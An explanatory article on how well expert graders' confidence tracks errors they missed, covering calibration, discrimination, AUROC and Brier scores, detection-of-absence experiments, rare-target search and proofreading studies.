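# Do graders know when they have missed an error? Confidence and accuracy in expert checking

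## What a grader's confidence means after a check

A grader is anyone who checks finished work and rules on whether it is correct, such as a proofreader, a code inspector, a diagnostician or an expert marking an AI system's answer. Suppose a mathematician reads a twelve-page solution line by line, finds nothing wrong and passes it. The editor who sent it asks how sure she is, and she says about 95%. He can treat that figure as a 5% risk that she missed an error, or he can compare it with the figures she gave for other solutions and send the ones she was less sure of to a second reader. These two uses rely on different properties of her confidence, and a grader's confidence can have either property without the other.

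### The four outcomes of a check

A grader either reports an error in a solution or gives a pass verdict, a ruling that the solution is correct. The table divides 1,000 hypothetical solutions by whether they contain an error and what the grader decides. It assumes that 300 contain an error, and that the grader finds 60% of those errors and reports none in the 700 sound solutions.

| | Grader reports an error | Grader passes the work |
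|---|---|---|
| Work contains an error | Error found: 180 | Missed error: 120 |
| Work is sound | False alarm: 0 | Sound work passed: 700 |

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how observers tell a signal from noise, calls these cells hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection (*Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*).

An error report leaves something behind. There is a line to point at, the author can dispute it, and the grader can go back and look again. A pass verdict leaves nothing of the kind. The grader who missed an error and the grader who passed sound work both have a clean page and much the same memory of reading it. To tell from the inside which of the two she is, the grader would have to notice the very thing she failed to notice. (Confidence that something is absent is a special case in laboratory work too.)

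Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reports an experiment close to this situation. He and Deanna Caputo asked a national sample of psychology graduate students to critique the methods of four studies and then rate how well they had done. The experimenters had varied the number of flaws in the studies, so some students missed more than others, but the number they missed did not affect their self-ratings. When shown the flaws they had missed, the students lowered their ratings of their own methodological skill, except for skills relevant to their own research.

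The same pair also used Boggle, a puzzle in which players look for words in a grid of letters. On average, players thought they had missed 18 words but had missed 154, and their guesses did not correlate with the actual numbers. A Boggle grid holds far more words than anyone finds in three minutes, so we can infer little from the size of that gap about someone checking a proof with one possible flaw. But the pattern held elsewhere in the series, which included spotting grammatical errors in a passage, according to Jarrett (2005) in *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns*. There too, self-ratings became far more accurate once people learned what they had missed.

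A missed error may still leave some trace. The mathematician may remember that she was tired by page nine, or that she accepted one step because it resembled a lemma she knew. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* suggests that such traces can be faint. On problems that invite a quick wrong answer, people who gave that answer reported confidence above the midpoint of the scale, though lower than that of people who answered correctly. A grader's confidence can help identify missed errors only if it is similarly lower when the grader has missed one.

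### The chance that an error remains

How sure should the mathematician be? Write *p* for the chance, before the check, that the solution contains an error, and *d* for the detection rate, the share of the errors present that she finds. Assume at most one error per solution and no false alarms. A clean check can then come about in two ways. Either the solution was sound, which has probability 1 − *p*, or it contained an error and she missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *pd*, and the share of clean checks that hide an error is

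*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.6, this is 0.12/0.82, or about 15%, which matches the table, where 120 of the 820 passed solutions contain an error. The check was worth doing because it halved the risk. Now suppose the mathematician believes that she catches 90% of errors. Using *d* = 0.9, she calculates 0.03/0.73 and reports a 4% risk. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is 96% sure of verdicts that are right 85% of the time. She is overconfident, meaning that her average stated confidence is higher than her actual accuracy.

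A wrong *p* can distort a grader's confidence just as much. A grader who knows that she catches 60% of errors, but thinks that only one solution in ten contains one, puts the chance of a missed error at 0.04/0.94, which is again about 4%. Nobody could tell from the two reports which belief is wrong, and the remedies differ. Telling this grader how often solutions of this kind are flawed would fix her problem. The previous grader needs to learn how often she misses errors, which requires someone to know where the errors were.

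By the formula, a clean check multiplies the odds of an error by 1 − *d*. A grader who believes her detection rate is 0.9 when it is 0.6 therefore understates the odds fourfold, whatever *p* was. Small mistakes about the rate matter more when it is near 1. For example, a grader who puts hers at 0.99 when it is 0.95 understates the odds fivefold. False alarms matter much less. If the mathematician also rejected a tenth of the sound solutions, the 15% would become 16%.

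*d* looks like the harder of the two quantities to know, partly because it varies with the type of error. Dunning describes a 2009 study in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then reviewed a video of themselves alongside an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, and the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the glove errors that the instructors caught, but only 24% of the errors with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs. A student who estimated her detection rate from the glove errors would put it near 0.9, when overall it was about half that.

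Dunning's general explanation for blind spots like these is that judging whether an answer is right often takes the same knowledge as producing a right answer, so a gap in that knowledge both causes a mistake and hides it. A grader's ignorance may therefore lower *d* without lowering her estimate of it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a grader's stated confidence matches the share of verdicts that are right. With perfect calibration, verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and warn that researchers often conflate it with calibration. Three invented graders show why the distinction matters. Each has passed 100 solutions and missed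 an error in 15 of them.

| Grader | Stated confidence | Verdicts that are right | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 85% on all 100 | 85 of 100 | none | 0.50 | 0.128 |
| Ben | 95% on 80, 45% on 20 | 76 of 80, 9 of 20 | none | 0.81 | 0.088 |
| Cleo | 99% on 80, 80% on 20 | 76 of 80, 9 of 20 | 10 points | 0.81 | 0.113 |

Routing means using a signal, such as the first grader's confidence, to choose which items get a second review. Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for routing because it is the same for every verdict. An editor with time to recheck 20 of her verdicts would have to choose them at random and would come across three of the 15 missed errors on average. Ben's 20 least confident verdicts contain 11 of the 15. Cleo's 20 least confident verdicts also contain 11, although she is overconfident everywhere and badly so on the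 doubtful cases.

Cleo's problem is also easier to fix than Ada's. Once the editor has a record of Cleo's results, he can read her 99% as 95% and her 80% as 45%, which makes her confidence as useful to him as Ben's. He can't do the same for Ada, because she always gives the same number. Li and Steyvers (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that rescaling an AI model's confidence scores afterwards can likewise often fix calibration, while better discrimination typically requires changes to the model's design or training.

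Experienced people can be more confident than novices without being better at telling which of their judgments are wrong. Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, put 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students in a mock-up of an emergency admission room. Each participant judged whether 25 simulated patients were at risk of a critical event and rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100. The two groups were equally accurate, at 73.5% for the nurses and 73.7% for the students. The nurses, who had twelve years of experience on average, were more confident, with a mean rating of 80 against the students' 73. The nurses were therefore overconfident by 6.6 points, while the students were underconfident by one. The groups did not differ significantly in discrimination, which is how well their confidence distinguished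 right judgments from wrong ones.

The students' near-perfect average slightly overstates how well their confidence matched their accuracy, though, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Yang and colleagues also computed a score that prevents this by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. The two groups tied on that score, and both tended to give confidence ratings that were too extreme.

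### AUROC and the Brier score

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Pairing each of Ben's 85 right verdicts with each of his 15 wrong ones gives 1,275 pairs. In 836 of them (76 × 11), the right verdict has 95% confidence and the wrong one 45%. Another 403 are ties, and in the remaining 36 the wrong verdict has the higher confidence. Ben's AUROC is therefore (836 + 201.5)/1,275, or 0.81. Cleo's is the same because the calculation uses only the order of the confidence ratings. Ada's is 0.5 because all of Ada's pairs are ties.

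AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". The curve plots the share of right verdicts above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong verdicts above it, as the threshold falls. Many studies instead report a plain correlation between confidence and correctness. Fleming and Lau advise against this because the overall level of confidence affects the correlation. A grader who marks everything "low confidence" out of modesty will show no correlation, even if she could have told her right verdicts from her wrong ones quite well.

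The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, each of Ben's 76 right verdicts adds 0.05² = 0.0025, and each of his four wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 45%, each of the nine right verdicts adds 0.3025, and each of the eleven wrong ones adds 0.2025. The total is 8.75, which divided by 100 verdicts gives a score of 0.0875.

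Fleming and Lau describe how the Brier score, where lower is better, splits into three parts. The first is the spread of the outcomes, accuracy times one minus accuracy, which is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 for all three graders. A penalty for miscalibration is added, and a credit for discrimination is subtracted. Ada has no penalty and no credit, so her score is 0.1275. Ben has a credit of 0.04, so his is 0.0875. Cleo has the same credit and a penalty of 0.026, so hers is 0.1135. An overconfident grader like Cleo can therefore have a better score than a perfectly calibrated one like Ada. The first part also depends only on accuracy, so a grader with easy material can get a good score without knowing anything about her own misses.

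### How difficulty changes the picture

AUROC has a related weakness. If a grader is purely guessing, nothing in her experience distinguishes her right verdicts from her wrong ones, so her AUROC has to be 0.5 however honest and self-aware she is. As the task gets easier, she begins to base her verdicts on real evidence, and her confidence can then help separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

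Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured this effect in three large data sets that included easier and harder versions of a two-choice task. AUROC was higher in the easiest condition than in the hardest by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. So if proofreaders show an AUROC of 0.8 and pathologists 0.7, the proofreaders may simply have had easier material.

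Meta-*d*′ is an attempt to deal with this. In signal detection theory, *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime", and unrelated to the detection rate *d* above) measures how well a person tells two kinds of item apart, here flawed and sound work. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that a person with ideal insight would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence. The two are in the same units, so researchers can divide meta-*d*′ by *d*′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the verdict, and 0.7 means that 30% of that evidence is lost on the way to the confidence rating. Rahnev found that meta-*d*′ by itself depends on difficulty about as strongly as AUROC does, while the ratio depends on it only slightly, and in the opposite direction.

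The ratio is better for asking whether one kind of grader has more insight than another. For an editor deciding which of this month's verdicts to recheck, raw AUROC is still the relevant number, because he can't change how hard those verdicts were to reach. Both measures need a lot of data. When Rahnev computed them from 50 judgments per person, the results from odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.86 for 100 judgments. The nurses in the simulation made 25 each. That can be enough to compare groups, but a discrimination score for a single expert would be mostly noise.

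Overconfidence also grows with difficulty, because confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder. This is called the hard-easy effect. When people choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions, they are typically overconfident on question sets where they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they get more right. Yang and colleagues saw the effect in their nurses, who were overconfident on the difficult patients and underconfident on the easy ones.

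Even a faultless reasoner would show this effect if she could not tell how hard each item was, as *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* points out for judgments about what people see. Some of the effect may still be a flaw in human judgment. The formula for remaining errors shows how it can arise for a faultless grader. Suppose she catches 90% of errors in the easy half of the solutions and 30% in the hard half, but cannot tell which solutions are which. Her average detection rate is 0.6, so with *p* = 0.3 she correctly reports 85% confidence in every pass. Her passes are right 96% of the time on the easy solutions and 77% on the hard ones. She is therefore calibrated overall, but underconfident on the easy solutions and overconfident on the hard ones.

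Some of the hard-easy effect is statistical rather than psychological. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so any comparison between overconfidence and difficulty uses accuracy twice. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle shows that if *a* is accuracy on a test and *f* is mean confidence, the covariance of *a* with *f* − *a* equals the covariance of *a* with *f*, minus the variance of *a*. This covariance is negative, which is the hard-easy effect, unless confidence varies from test to test at least as much as accuracy does, and it almost never does. Even a judge whose every probability is exactly right will have unlucky tests, and on those she will look both worse at the task and overconfident. Merkle concludes that researchers cannot use the effect to tell good judges from bad ones.

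Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reached a similar view from data in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. They reviewed studies with two-choice general-knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect nearly vanished once they corrected for this overlap and for the fact that random errors at the top of a confidence scale can only lower a rating.

The nurses' result avoids the problem of luck because the researchers had sorted the patients into easy and difficult beforehand. But the difficult patients were those whose vital signs suggested one outcome and who had the other, so a nurse who read the signs correctly would tend to predict the wrong outcome. Errors that graders miss in a careful check are often misleading in a similar way, since graders usually catch a step that looks wrong. Whatever the cause of the effect, an editor with a batch of unusually difficult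 solutions should expect more missed errors than his graders' stated confidence implies.

### Confidence in one item and the share of errors caught

Researchers ask graders about their confidence in two ways. Some ask how sure a grader is of a single verdict, such as that a solution is correct. Others ask for an estimate over the whole job, such as the share of a manuscript's errors she thinks she caught. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* treats item-by-item judgments and overall estimates as two ways to measure calibration. The two are much the same for a set of quiz questions, because the person knows how many questions there were and only has to guess how many she got right. But a proofreader doesn't know how many errors there were, so to estimate the share she caught, she has to estimate how many she missed. The Boggle players were making that kind of estimate when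 they said 18 and the answer was 154.

The two kinds of answer can also differ widely for the same piece of checking. Suppose a manuscript has 20 errors and a proofreader has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. She is well calibrated if she says she caught about 90% of the errors, but far too confident if she says she is 90% sure none remain, because her chance of catching all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

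An overall estimate is also less useful afterwards, because it does not show which page to reread and no one can compute an AUROC from a single number. Fleming and Lau add that a single rating cannot separate how confident someone generally is from how well she can tell her right judgments from her wrong ones. A proofreader who says she caught 90% of the errors but caught only 60% may still have a fair idea of which pages she read badly, or she may have no idea.

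## Detection experiments: confidence that nothing is there

In detection experiments on vision, an observer looks at a patch of visual noise that contains a faint pattern on half of the trials. She answers "yes" or "no" to whether the pattern was there, then rates her confidence. A "no" corresponds to a pass verdict, and a "no" when the pattern was there corresponds to a missed error. The experimenter knows which answers are misses because he chose which trials had the pattern.

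Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, ran this task with 35 people in a brain scanner. Each patch appeared for 33 milliseconds, and the pattern was a set of faint stripes. In separate blocks, the stripes were always there and people judged which way they tilted. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that accuracy was about equal on the two tasks, at 75% for detection and 76% for tilt. Participants could earn a bonus by giving high confidence ratings when they were right and low ones when they were wrong.

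The researchers then computed AUROC separately for each answer. For "no" answers, it measures how well confidence separates correct rejections from misses. It was lower for "no" answers than for "yes" answers or tilt judgments. People gave their top confidence rating to 46% of their "yes" answers and 26% of their "no" answers. But they tended to use the whole scale for both, so the weaker discrimination wasn't just a reluctance to report high confidence.

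Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2014), in *The subjective experience of object recognition*, found a similar weakness with degraded or briefly flashed photographs. In one task, their 46 participants said whether a picture contained an animal or only scrambled texture. In the other, every picture contained an animal, and they said whether it was, for instance, a cat. Accuracy was 73% to 74% in both. AUROC was 0.09 lower for "no animal" answers than for "not a cat" answers. For "yes" answers, the two tasks differed by only 0.01.

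People were about equally confident in their misses in the two tasks. The gap arose because they were less confident in their correct "no" answers when there was no animal to see. Someone who says "not a cat" has often seen something else, such as a fish, while someone who says "no animal" has only failed to see one. A grader can sometimes get evidence that the work is right, for example by recomputing a total a different way and getting the same figure, instead of just reading the sum and noticing nothing wrong. Her confidence might then be a better guide to whether she has missed an error, although these experiments did not test that.

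### What the observer would have noticed

One explanation is that people have to infer absence from the belief that they would have noticed the thing if it were there. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (Mazor, 2025) gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a powerful smell. He smells nothing, so he sniffs a mandarin to check whether his nose is working. Smelling the mandarin gives him no information about the shop's stock, but it makes him surer that there are no durians. In the formula for remaining error, this corresponds to checking his detection rate.

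If this is right, people's confidence that something is absent should depend on what they believe about their own eyesight, even when the belief is wrong. Schipper and Mazor, in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, tested this with 214 people who looked for a letter in flickering noise. The letters were slightly easier to detect when the display was small, but most participants did not realise this. Afterwards, 92 said small letters were harder to detect and 38 said large ones were. Participants were more confident with small displays when they correctly reported a letter (0.83 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), but more confident with large displays when they correctly reported that there was no letter (0.78 against 0.76).

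These effects are small, and the evidence is incomplete. A mathematical model of an ideal observer, fitted to the data, wrongly predicted more confidence in absence for small displays. In a second experiment, 138 people rated their chances before each display appeared. They again favoured large displays, but those who favoured them most did not show a larger effect in their later confidence in absence. Encouragingly for graders, the effect of size on confidence in absence shrank over just 64 trials in the first experiment, where participants learned after each trial whether they had been right.

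On this account, a grader's confidence in a pass verdict depends heavily on how good she thinks she is at catching errors in that kind of work. Her confidence can identify missed errors only if that estimate rises and falls with her real detection rate from one piece of work to the next. People seem to differ in whether they adjust in this way. In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press covered parts of a letter display in three experiments with about 250 people each. Covering more of the display reliably made some people slower to decide that the letter was absent and others faster. The researchers attribute this to differences in how far people allow for poor visibility, rather than in how well they see. Two graders with the same detection rate might likewise differ in whether they become less sure when an error would be hard to spot.

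### Errors that leave little evidence

Another explanation is that patterns vary in how strongly they register, while patches without a pattern all look much alike. Signal detection theorists call this unequal variance, because the evidence varies more when there is something to detect. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, suggest that unequal variance may account for the results with animals and cats. This explanation does not require the observer to have mistaken beliefs about herself.

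The table shows how this could work for an invented grader who checks 100 sound items and 100 flawed ones. She bases both her verdict and her confidence on how much evidence of an error she sees.

| Evidence of an error | Verdict and confidence | Sound items | Flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass, high | 40 | 15 |
| Slight | Pass, low | 35 | 15 |
| Moderate | Error, low | 20 | 20 |
| Strong | Error, high | 5 | 50 |

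When the grader reports an error, she is highly confident in 50 of the 70 correct verdicts and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. When she passes an item, she is highly confident in 40 of the 75 correct verdicts and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and her AUROC is 0.52. Her confidence in the wrong passes is reasonable, because the errors she missed were hard to see and the items look to her like sound work. A checking method that made subtle errors more visible would help, but more insight into her own abilities would not help much.

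The two explanations are compatible. An observer still has to decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes", and Mazor argues that choosing this threshold well depends on knowing how strongly a pattern would register if it were present.

### Lapses of attention

An observer can also miss a pattern because her mind was elsewhere. People seem better at distinguishing these misses from true absences, which requires being able to tell that their mind was elsewhere. Kanai, Walsh and Tseng (2010), whose experiments Kellij and colleagues describe, made people miss a target in six ways. Three weakened the image itself, for example by lowering its contrast or showing a mask straight afterwards. The other three strained attention, for example by giving people a second task or not telling them where to look. People's confidence distinguished misses from true absences when their attention was strained,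 but not when the image was weakened.

Kellij and colleagues repeated the comparison with 35 students who watched rapid streams of pictures. Some targets were partly scrambled, and others came so soon after an earlier target that people often failed to notice them. Accuracy was about 70% for both kinds of target. Confidence again distinguished correct "no" answers from misses better when the misses came from inattention rather than scrambling, although the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

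A likely reason is that people can notice their attention slipping and allow for it. A mathematician who remembers being tired by page nine has some warning that she may have missed an error there, but none about a false step on page four that she read attentively and found convincing. If graders resemble these observers, their confidence should be more useful for finding pages they skimmed than for finding errors they looked at and accepted.

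### How general the asymmetry is

People can be more confident when they report that nothing is there than when they report that something is, yet be worse at telling which of their reports of absence are wrong. In *Audiovisual congruency drives confidence in presence and absence*, Porte, Mazor and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 48 and 54 participants, in which people tried to detect a faint tone, a faint circle or both. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants were about four points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they reported that nothing was there than when they reported a stimulus. Yet the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ was lower for reports of absence, by 0.53 in one experiment and 0.62 in the other.

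It is less clear whether the asymmetry applies when there is plenty to see and only one feature is missing. In *Stage 2 Registered Report* (2021), Mazor, Moran and Fleming ran six experiments, with more than 100 people in each, on pairs of shapes such as Q and O. An O is a Q without its tail, so the researchers expected "O" answers to resemble "no" answers. People were less confident in "O" answers. AUROC was 0.68 for "O" and 0.72 for "Q", but a slight preference for one answer over the other could explain that gap. With C and O, where the O lacks the C's opening, AUROC was higher for "O" (0.75) than for "C" (0.70).

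The researchers concluded that the asymmetry probably originates in early visual processing rather than in a general habit of assuming absence until something contradicts it. That weakens the case for applying it to graders, since a proof with a missing condition is as easy to see on the page as any other proof. The argument from unequal variance applies more widely, to any checking in which some errors are obvious and others leave almost no evidence.

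### Witnesses who reject a line-up

Police line-ups show a similar pattern with much richer material. Brewer and Wells (2006), in *The Confidence–Accuracy Relationship in Eyewitness Identification*, showed 1,200 people a simulated crime and asked them to identify two people from it in eight-person line-ups, some of which did not include the right person. Witnesses' confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy when they picked someone, but not when they said that the person wasn't there.

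Wixted and Wells (2017) argued in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that highly confident identifications of a suspect are usually right, provided the police run a fair line-up and record the witness's confidence immediately. Sauer, Palmer and Brewer (2019) urged more caution in *Pitfalls in Using Eyewitness Confidence to Diagnose the Accuracy of an Individual Identification Decision*, because a confident witness can be wrong even under good conditions. Their disagreement is mainly about witnesses who pick someone, and it gives little reason to trust a witness's confidence that the culprit is not in the line-up.

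Confidence in a rejection is also harder to interpret than confidence in a "no" to a single faint patch, because the witness gives one rating for eight faces and may be certain about seven of them but doubtful about the eighth. An editor can avoid this problem by asking for a separate rating for each page of a solution.

### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, about half the trials contained something to find. Errors in real work can be much rarer, and people miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for a tool in cluttered displays and varied how many of the displays contained one. The last column of the table shows the remaining error, calculated by putting the study's miss rates into the formula and assuming no false alarms.

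| Displays with a target | Targets missed | "Absent" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

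Searchers do notice some of these misses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back an answer they had just given, and people caught many of their own mistakes. They had got used to answering "absent" and had pressed the key too quickly. But with simulated luggage X-rays, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still often missed some types of rare targets when they could correct their answers (*Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*).

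As targets become rare, a searcher should be less sure that she is finding most of them but surer of each "absent" answer. In the table, she misses four times as large a share of the targets when they are rare, but each "absent" answer is about twenty times less likely to be wrong. An editor who sees high confidence in every verdict therefore can't conclude that his graders are still catching errors at the old rate. The same caution applies when graders have heard that an AI system is usually right.

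People may not even adjust their confidence in individual answers for what they know to expect. Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, told observers which tilts to expect in each block of trials. A faultless reasoner's confidence ratings would have differed quite a lot between blocks, but the observers' ratings did not reflect what they had been told. Something was always visible in this tilt task, so the result is only indirect evidence about searches for rare targets.

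### From faint patches to finished work

The observer can't look again at a patch that vanishes after 33 milliseconds. A grader can reread a step, try an example or work out the answer herself, so she may be able to trace a vague doubt to a specific error. But the observer knows exactly what she is looking for. Mazor points out that a missing J is easy to notice between an I and a K, where people know what should be there, but much harder to notice when they don't know where to expect it. A grader usually has no list of the errors a solution might contain, so she has little basis for judging whether she would have noticed them.

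A grader also has to decide when to stop looking. In visual search, people appear to stop when they believe they would have found the target by then, and that belief can be wrong. A reversed N stands out at once among normal Ns, but people looking for one still check the letters one by one before they report that it is absent. Underestimating how easily they would notice it only slows them down. A grader who wrongly believes she would notice an error immediately will stop too early and be confident that there is none.

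## Proofreaders estimating how many errors they caught

Researchers can measure how many errors a proofreader misses by planting known errors, called seeded errors, in a text. In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016) planted 16 in each of four passages of about 240 words, on topics such as elephants and the history of criminal law. They recruited 31 undergraduates (average age 20) and 31 older adults (average age 78). Each person had three minutes to circle the errors in a passage on paper, and then did the same with another passage. Before each passage, they predicted what percentage of the errors they would find, and afterwards they estimated what percentage they had found.

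On average, the proofreaders predicted they would find 65% of the errors, found 53%, and afterwards thought they had found 66%. Their estimates were no better after the task than before it. A proofreader who circled eight or nine errors and thought that was 66% of them was implying that the passage had about 13 errors and that she had missed four or five. The passage actually had 16, so she had missed seven or eight.

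Practice on the first passage did not improve the estimates for the second. Participants received no feedback, and Hargis and colleagues suggest that people may need it, or more than two passages, before they adjust their estimates. Feedback did lead Dunning's psychology students to lower their self-ratings.

The average gap between estimate and result was 20.5 points for the younger group and 22.1 for the older. That is nearly twice the average overestimate, probably because it ignores whether each estimate was too high or too low. If so, underestimates made up more than a fifth of the total gap in points, and an editor who took 12 points off every estimate would make those underestimates worse.

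### The errors they missed

The passages contained four errors of each of four types. These are the shares that each group found, averaged over both passages:

| Type of error | Example | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling of a short word | "cheif" | 73% | 69% |
| Misspelling of a long word | "herbavorous" | 48% | 49% |
| Word that sounds like the right one | "piece" for "peace" | 62% | 57% |
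| Wrong verb form | "females tends" | 44% | 31% |

In other experiments, proofreaders missed wrong words more often than misspellings that do not form a word. They also missed more errors in function words, such as "the" and "of", than in content words such as nouns and verbs. Saint-Aubin, Losier and colleagues, in *Are Letter Detection and Proofreading Tasks Equivalent?*, report the same difference between function and content words when readers search for misspellings. Readers are also worse at spotting an error in a word they could have predicted from context.

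The long misspellings are an exception to the first of these patterns, since participants missed more of them than of the sound-alike words. One likely reason is that some people don't know how to spell "herbivorous". Nearly everyone knows the difference between "piece" and "peace", so people who miss that error have probably read what they expected to see. They have no reason to doubt what they read, whereas a proofreader who is unsure of a spelling may feel some doubt. This difference in confidence is a guess, because Hargis and colleagues did not ask for a separate estimate for each type of error.

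Eye movements give the guess some support. When readers fail to notice that a small word is missing, repeated or swapped with the word next to it, their eyes show no sign that they registered the error.

### Who finds more errors

The two age groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they found or in how far off their estimates were, but with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The older adults did find fewer of the wrong verb forms, although the pattern across error types was not significant (*p* = 0.07). Other researchers compared 24 younger and 24 older adults and found that the older group did just as well on spelling errors but worse on errors of grammar or meaning, especially in difficult passages. So the claim that proofreading does not decline with age is better supported for spelling than for grammar.

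People who rated themselves as more motivated tended to find more errors, but motivation did not correlate in either age group with how accurately they estimated that number. The correlation between motivation and errors found was 0.53 on both passages among the older adults and about 0.3 among the younger adults. Older adults found the passages more interesting (6.4 out of 10, against 5.2), but interest was not related to the number of errors found or to the accuracy of the estimates. Another 31 young adults did the task on a computer screen. They found fewer errors than those who had worked on paper, and their estimates were about as inaccurate.

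Many writers believe that their own text is the hardest to proofread, because they see what they meant to write. Psychologists link this to the self-generation effect, the tendency to remember material better after producing it oneself. An early experiment, in which students wrote an essay and proofread it 20 minutes later, supported the belief. Two later eye-tracking experiments did not reliably reproduce this result. The first found no effect, and the second found only a weak, non-significant one, even after participants had studied the text until they were overfamiliar with it. Students found more errors if they spent longer on the text or scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Reading comprehension did not predict how many errors they found.

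### The illusion of knowing

Unlike a misspelling, a contradiction can involve two sentences that are each fine on their own. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, asked 94 psychology students to read three short texts and search for contradictions. An experimenter first showed them the contradictions in a practice text. In two of each student's texts, the last two sentences contradicted each other, and the third text had no contradiction. The students worked at their own pace with the whole text in front of them, then rated how well they understood it, from 1 ("very little") to 4 ("very well"). The researchers counted a student as having an illusion of knowing if the student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4.

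Half the students read single paragraphs, and the others read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also worded the contradictions in two ways. For example, one text described frequent swings in voters' preferences, and its last sentence either referred to "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it, or presented stability as a new conclusion. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts, with 47 students in each row.

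| Text | Missed the contradiction | Rated understanding 3 or 4 | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, worded as known | 11% | 77% | 6% |
| One paragraph, worded as new | 32% | 66% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as known | 36% | 74% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, worded as new | 62% | 85% | 51% |

Illusions were more common in the longer texts and when the contradiction was worded as new. (At one point the paper states the effect of wording the wrong way round, contradicting its own results, and apparently nobody caught this before it was printed.)

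High ratings were most common in the version where students missed the contradiction most often. Across all four versions, students missed the contradiction in 31% of the texts they rated 4, 32% of those they rated 3, and 46% of those they rated 1 or 2. If we treat the ratings as confidence, they separate students who found the contradiction from those who missed it with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance.

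That figure may be a little unfair to the students. They were rating how well they understood the text, not how confident they were that it had no contradictions, and a student who has just found a contradiction has good reason to say the text made less sense. An editor would also want to compare the ratings students gave when they missed a contradiction with the ratings they gave when they correctly passed a sound text, but the paper doesn't report the latter.

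Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until they hit a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A reader who misses a contradiction notices no problem, so their confidence doesn't change. The observers looking for faint patterns had a similar difficulty when they missed one.

### Noticing a contradiction and repairing it

Readers who don't report a contradiction may still have noticed it. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981) describes an earlier experiment by Baker in which college students read passages with planted confusions. When asked afterwards to find the confusions, the students correctly identified only 38%. But their recall of the passages and their comments showed that many had dealt with the confusions as they read, for instance by making an inference that resolved them or deciding they were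 too trivial to bother with.

This objection is weaker against the illusion of knowing, because Glenberg and colleagues told their students to look for contradictions. The students also reported contradictions in texts that had none (17% of the one-paragraph texts and 30% of the three-paragraph ones), so they weren't generally reluctant to report them. In a pilot study with a longer text, the researchers interviewed readers afterwards, and none said they had noticed the contradiction without reporting it.

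Baker and Anderson then looked for signs that readers notice inconsistencies as they read. They showed 90 undergraduates history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time, and recorded how long they spent on each. The students spent longer on sentences that conflicted with others. But when they saw the paragraphs again later and had to say which sentence, if any, was inconsistent, about a third of their answers were wrong. Warning half of them in advance made no difference. Students who had slowed down at an inconsistency were no more likely to identify it later.

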